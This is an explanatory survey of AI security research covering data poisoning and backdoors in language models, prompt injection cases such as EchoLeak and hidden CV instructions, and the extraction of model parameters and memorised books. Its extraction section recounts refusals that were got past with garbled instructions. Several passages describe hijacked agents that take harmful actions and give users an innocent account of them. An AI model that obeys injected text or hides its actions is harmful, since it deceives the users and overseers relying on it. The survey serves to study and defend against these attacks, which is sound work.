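Until 2025, researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining text usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

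The attack aimed only to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant visibly worse text.

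The attack never worked reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the training text at every size, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents. According to Anthropic's account, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400–500 for the larger ones.

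Developers train larger models on more text. This would make poisoning harder if an attacker had to plant a constant share of the training documents, because the number needed would grow with the dataset. But if a constant number of documents is enough, the extra text gives no protection, and a larger dataset also draws on more sources where an outsider can publish.

In two further experiments, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the first, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to add a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the finding held at poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the finding held even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

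Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into a particular training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

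In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of three models, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models, on clean data, as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command. They tried two triggers: a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, and ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

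| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Larger models were more vulnerable on average, but results varied widely between runs. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84% with the ordinary trigger.

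These results took about half a million poisoned documents. With 250, the attack failed completely in all five tests. Hu and colleagues' documents were about an eighth as long as those in the 2025 study, but length does not explain the failure. Even 2,500 of them, with slightly more text in total than the 2025 study's 250, gave success rates of only 0% to 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference, but the results do not support the claim that this behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents.

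*SilentCall* (2026) found a threshold for another agent backdoor, which makes a model call a tool in secret. In 161 fine-tuning runs, a 4-billion-parameter model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it usually did from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the 2025 study. Together, the experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends strongly on the behaviour and, for simple behaviours, hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

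### Whether later training removes the effect

Training after pretraining may remove a backdoor planted by an attacker. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They did not test the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of poison without a trigger before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations. They added text that favoured one company over a rival, at 0.1% of training tokens, and compared how often the poisoned model and a clean model preferred that company. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the poisoned version preferred it 18.6 points more often before fine-tuning and 7.4 points more often afterwards. For the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the difference fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points.

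Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived further training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer commands. Before fine-tuning, it worked on only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Testing the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger.

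No simple rule fits all the evidence on whether poisoning survives later training. If later training data never contain the trigger, they put little pressure on the model to unlearn its response, which could explain why the company preference faded while the command backdoor remained. But the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also had a trigger, and clean preference training deactivated it in all three model sizes shown. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models. A developer therefore cannot assume that later training has removed a backdoor, and cannot easily check without knowing the trigger.

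### Medical misinformation

False medical claims in training data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training set, with medical misinformation written by a language model. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the trained models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar results for models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

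Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, raised harmful content by 4.8%. The headline calls the whole model "compromised", which is too strong for an increase of that size. Unlike a backdoor, false claims about vaccines compete with many accurate texts on the same subject, so the amount of accurate text probably matters. A false claim about a rare disease would compete with fewer accurate texts.

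The researchers did not put their articles on the web, but their hospital, NYU Langone, describes how an attacker could hide such text from visitors in a page's code, where crawlers would still collect it.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, so about one alert in five was false. The check works regardless of how the error got into the model, including by accident, but it cannot confirm a correct claim too new to be in the database.

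### Provenance, filtering and scanning

Provenance records list the source and date of each training item. If a dataset's publisher also provides a fingerprint of every picture, calculated from its contents, a downloader can reject pictures that have changed since. This stops the attack through expired addresses, but also excludes pictures that their owners have merely resized. Fingerprints do not help if the picture was poisoned from the start. Graf and colleagues suggest recording which parts of a page are visitors' comments, then removing those parts or filtering them more strictly, though this would lose useful discussion along with the poison. If someone discovers an attack later, the developer can use the records to find what else came from the same source, but may have to retrain the model to remove the attack's effects.

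Filters remove suspicious or low-quality documents before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, they removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they were mostly rejecting poor pages rather than recognising poison. When a small number of poisoned documents is enough, a filter has to catch almost all of them. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and the filter catches 95%, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues found that the kind of document that was harder to filter was also more effective. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed nonsensical poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

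Backdoor scanning examines the finished model. A scanner for image classifiers, for example, looks for one small pattern that makes the model put every picture in the same category. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested whether an attacker can plant a trigger that is much harder to discover than to plant. The triggers required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. For every number of strings tested, a defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn the trigger rule as the attacker had needed to plant it. This is encouraging, but the defender's examples have to include inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding the first of these is the hard part, so a scan that finds nothing does not prove that the model is clean.

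Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. This works whatever the trigger is, but it slows the agent down and doesn't prevent false statements.

### Partition-and-vote training

A developer who wants a guarantee can limit how much any one training example influences the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's contents, so an attacker cannot move other examples by adding one. The final answer is the one that gets the most votes from the models.

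Adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of examples added or removed is at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

With 160 votes for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, the certificate covers up to 50 changes to the training data. After 50 changes the count could be 110 to 110, so if ties go to the runner-up, the limit is 49. Editing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the certificate covers only about 25 edited examples.

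*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not cause an error in a model trained on clean data. As with randomized smoothing, a certified answer can still be wrong.

Accuracy is lower because each model learns from a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the largest number of training examples that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

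| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more parts gives more votes, but on the photographs it made the individual models so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can first learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on the photographs and withstood 392 changed labels.

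*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger guarantees by using each example in several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand at most a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If so, these voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. Under such a defence, collecting more clean data does protect a model, because the data can then be split into more parts of the same size.

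Splitting the training data among models that vote on the output is impractical for pretraining a large language model. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used for a 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens each, enough to train models of about 26 million parameters.

Poisoning is more manageable in fine-tuning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a defense in which several fine-tuned models vote on each token. In a test on a small language model against one attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data, voting among 20 models cut the attack's measured success rate from 35.7% to 1.49%. However, 20 votes can only certify an answer against at most ten added or removed examples, and the developer has to run all 20 models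 for every token.

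## Prompt injection

An attacker who cannot alter a language model's training data can still put text where the trained model will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to judge whether CVs meet the requirements. One candidate adds text to their CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve the application. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

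### One sequence of tokens

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from everything that came before it:

p(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, document)

The three parts on the right reach the model as one sequence. Developers put markers between them and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but the model's response to a marker is only a learned tendency. The calculation has no separate step that determines which tokens can serve as instructions. Making the model ignore every instruction in a document would not help, because a user may well want it to follow the steps in a manual.

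Databases have a similar weakness, and engineers know how to fix it. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by pasting whatever surname the visitor types into a command in SQL, the usual database language. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or change the whole database. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank. The database can then only compare what the visitor typed with surnames.

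A language model has no step that fixes the structure of its input. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted something similar in December 2025. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw. With a language model, he argues, they should assume that the trick will sometimes work, limit the damage, and not use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

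### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines an indirect injection as one in which an adversary places the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model processes during someone else's task. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, wants to reserve "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls a user's own attempts to make a model misbehave jailbreaking. The distinction matters because the user is the attacker in jailbreaking but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

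According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send information out. An assistant that reads private files and strangers' emails but cannot send anything may write a misleading summary, but it cannot leak the data. If an assistant can send messages but reads only what its user wrote, no outsider can instruct it. A single email tool can meet all three conditions, because an inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send replies.

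Other kinds of harm need only untrusted text and a way to act, as with the candidate's hidden line, which stole nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing email that makes an assistant mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

### EchoLeak

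Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, along with internal documents, as background. Copilot then followed the instructions and wrote an answer containing confidential details, formatted so that the employee's software sent them in a request to an outside server. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the answer did not mention the email. An attacker could have obtained anything in the emails and files that Copilot could read for that employee.

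Microsoft had installed three safeguards: a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and a list of sites the software was allowed to contact. The researchers got past all of them and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft and the researchers published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

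Willison lists more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, in which researchers had demonstrated similar thefts before EchoLeak. EchoLeak stands out because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, which understates the earlier evidence.

Willison also observes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. The model remains just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and there may be other routes. In June 2025, researchers reported a related flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company that monitored its employees' machines could have missed it.

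### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Nothing about any particular attack | A new wording works |
| Filtering the incoming text | Nothing about any particular attack | The filter misses the instruction |
| Limiting permissions | The agent cannot do what it has no permission to do | It misuses the permissions it has |
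| Human approval | Listed actions need someone's consent | The person consents without noticing |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add actions, and each action must satisfy a written policy | A permitted action uses false information |

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on conversations in which a web page or tool contradicted the developer or the user, to teach it to follow the higher-ranking source. This kind of training does not limit which tasks an agent can attempt, and recent models resist injections far better than their predecessors. The training makes injections less likely to succeed but does not prevent them all. Marking untrusted passages as data does not prevent all attacks either, and David C recommends it only as a way to make them harder.

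A filter is a second model or a set of rules that looks for instructions in the text before the agent reads it. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, measures how well a filter blocks attacks and how much it interferes with the agent's ordinary work. In its original tests with GPT-4o, a trained detector let about 8% of attacks through, but it flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed about 41% of its ordinary tasks instead of 69%. Later filters are less disruptive. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which also checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, as VentureBeat reports, and Meta said it lowered the share of tasks completed by about five percentage points. These figures are for attacks that were not designed with the filter in mind, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025)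 found that attackers can defeat most published defences by adapting to them.

Limits on an agent's permissions hold however an injected instruction is worded. David C passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, so an agent reading a stranger's email could not open the company's files. But many tasks require the permissions an attacker wants. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can have it send confidential data in a plausible message. One AgentDojo defence lets the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text, then removes the rest. It let about 7% of attacks through and did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but in about one test case in six, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

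Human approval helps if the person sees the actual action, such as the recipient and the attached file, rather than the agent's description of it. Dziemian and colleagues note that a hijacked agent can give an innocent account of what it did, and that the full logs are too long for people to check effectively. People also tire of frequent approval requests. Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has by default replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, which, like a filter, may miss attacks.

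### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, comes closest to a parameterised query. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user writes, "Send Monday's minutes to the address in Maria's last message."

1. A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds Maria's message, extracts an address from it, finds the minutes and sends them.
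2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the message and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan and attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the action.

An order in the message to delete the user's files has no effect, because the planning model never sees the message and the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker who controls the message can still supply a false address. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also tracks where values come from. If only the people at the meeting may read the minutes, the policy blocks the email to the false address.

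In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure than choosing tools in advance, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and predicts that the gap in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because writing a program takes longer than choosing a tool.

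The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write for each set of tools. It also applies only to actions and doesn't ensure that the output is true. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's author can still influence what the summary says. Some requests also can't be planned in advance. If the user says "Do whatever Maria asks in her message", the message determines the actions by design, so anyone who can write in Maria's name can control them.

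Other designs give up some of the guarantee for flexibility. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes two that use a language model at every step. In DRIFT, the model checks whether the agent's next action fits a plan made at the start. In Progent, the model updates a list of permitted actions, which ordinary code then enforces. Both rely on a model during the task to help decide which actions are allowed, whereas CaMeL uses fixed rules to make the final decision about each action.

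### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues organised the largest public test, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

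Participants submitted about 68,000 attacks for judging, and 8,648 of these (13%) succeeded. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information. On the other hand, the totals include exploratory attempts.

Gray Swan turned successful attacks into a benchmark for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

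| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, failed within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, and most others failed in 24–53%. Such figures go out of date quickly. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% by September, but by then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed some test conditions.

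A fixed set of attacks is also easier to resist than an attacker who learns, so Anthropic reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that trains on the test scenarios themselves. The table shows results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards filter incoming text and, for the browser, also check outgoing actions. Testers, not Shade, developed the browser attacks, and they did so against an older model.

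| Setting | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.3%, 2.1% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.9%, 12.8% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.6%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

Most of the coding failures occurred because Fable 5.1 has a classifier that diverts requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no safeguards, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack happened there. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The protection against hacking had therefore increased the risk from prompt injection. These results do not show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks,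 which may have been different in kind, and users get the combined system in any case.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved more clearly in agents that control a screen. VentureBeat reports that in February, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of such scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. That is 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, compared with 2 for Fable 5.1.

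The zero for browsers should be interpreted cautiously. By the rule of three, even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.7%, and attackers do not choose situations at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a commissioned test of Claude Code found no successful attacks in 720 runs, but an independent researcher's attacks later succeeded about 60–80% of the time in a small, targeted test.

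### How low rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured risk also rises steeply, but more slowly than that, so the attempts cannot be independent with the same odds.

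A simple explanation that fits all three figures is that 37% of cases never yield, while each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate would then be 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% for a single attempt, rising to 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, when nearly all the vulnerable cases would have yielded. The number of vulnerable cases and which ones they are cannot be determined from the single-attempt rate alone.

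An attacker can also target many people once each. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, an email that reaches a thousand assistants will hijack one of them on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hijacking at least one is 63%. If the same wording tends to work on all assistants or none, the average is still one, but the attacker is more likely to get either no victims or many.

David C recommends logging what a model reads and which tools it tries to use, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed attempts can reveal it. This works against someone who keeps trying one company's agent, but if an attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies, each company has only a single failed attempt to notice.

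## Extraction of models and training data

An attacker with the same access as any other customer can send queries to a model and infer its parameters or training records from the answers. This does not require hijacking an assistant or copying the model's files from a server.

### Solving for the parameters

The clinic's glucose formula has two parameters, a weight of 0.03 and a constant of −4.2. Suppose the clinic sells risk estimates online and keeps the parameters secret. A customer asks about readings of 100 and 200 mg/dL and receives probabilities of 0.23148 and 0.85815. Rearranging the formula for p gives

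z = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is −1.2 for the first reading and 1.8 for the second. An extra 100 mg/dL raised z by 3, so the weight is 0.03, and the constant is −1.2 − 3 = −4.2. The customer now has a perfect copy and can stop paying.

A logistic model with d inputs has d weights and one constant. Each exact probability the model returns gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 non-redundant queries are enough to recover them. The attacker can set every input to zero to find the constant, then set one input at a time to 1 to find its weight.

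Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. At Google's prices, this cost less than ten cents, regardless of how many records the owner had used for training. A neural network's equations are not linear, so the attacker instead trains a copy to reproduce its answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

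### Output rounding and query limits

Rounding the answers does little to prevent extraction. If the clinic returns whole percentages, the customer receives 23% and 86% and calculates a weight of 0.0302 and a constant of −4.23. Even with answers rounded to the nearest ten percent, the copy's predicted risk passes 50% at a glucose level of 139 instead of 140. Further queries average out the remaining error.

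If the clinic returned only "high risk" or "low risk", the customer could still find the boundary between them by repeatedly halving the search range. For a range of 20 to 600 mg/dL, ten queries locate the boundary to within 1 mg/dL. The answers do not reveal the weight, because a weight of 0.06 and a constant of −8.4 would produce the same answers, but a customer who only wants to reproduce the decisions does not need it. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities, and their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

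A limit on queries cannot stop an extraction attack that needs only 41, but it can slow attacks that need millions if the company can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

### The last layer of production models

Large language models have far too many parameters for this method, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last step multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix W to produce a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the lists of logits cannot vary freely. With h = 2 and three tokens, for example, every list is a point on the same plane. An attacker collects lists until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h. The attacker can also use these lists to compute W, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

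Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. Using this feature, the researchers moved four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, and repeated this until they had measured every token in the vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, by querying its API, at a cost of $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimension (the length of the model's internal vectors) of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested, forbidding customers to adjust logits and see log-probabilities in the same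 query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, so the attack falls far short of copying a whole model.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own parameters and resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of question the developer asked. Hiding the teacher's output probabilities does not prevent distillation, because the developer can train the student on the text of the answers alone.

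AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

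*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, accuses six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly got past regional restrictions by buying access through resellers that hide their customers' identities. The agencies advise American developers to share information with one another, watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers who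 were wrongly suspected.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so they can have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the distilled data. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that this figure had convinced markets that leading models could be cheap. However, a billion tokens of output from Claude Sonnet 4 cost $15,000 at list price, so buying several billion would hardly change the total. The student model's developer saves more by not paying for the research behind the teacher model's answers.

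Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, before the advisory, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of tokens a company extracted does not show how well its model would have performed without them.

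### Memorisation and extraction

A language model has memorised a passage if training on that passage made it unusually probable. The passage may still be hard to extract, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the model generates it in 61% of attempts. At 50% per token, the model generates it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

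A model can also reproduce a passage that was not in its training data, if the words are predictable enough. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended.

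| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | Later passages reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% or less |

About a quarter of the short matches would therefore be expected without any memorisation, but hardly any of the long ones.

The researchers also compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a newer novel by the same author. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but an attacker could reliably obtain only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

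### Books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first part of a book's opening and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from it. They counted only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

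| Model | Garbled versions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These results come from the best runs, and the settings differed between models, so they cannot be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter and may have memorised much more than 4%. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and every model failed at the first step. The researchers informed the companies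 in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some systems.

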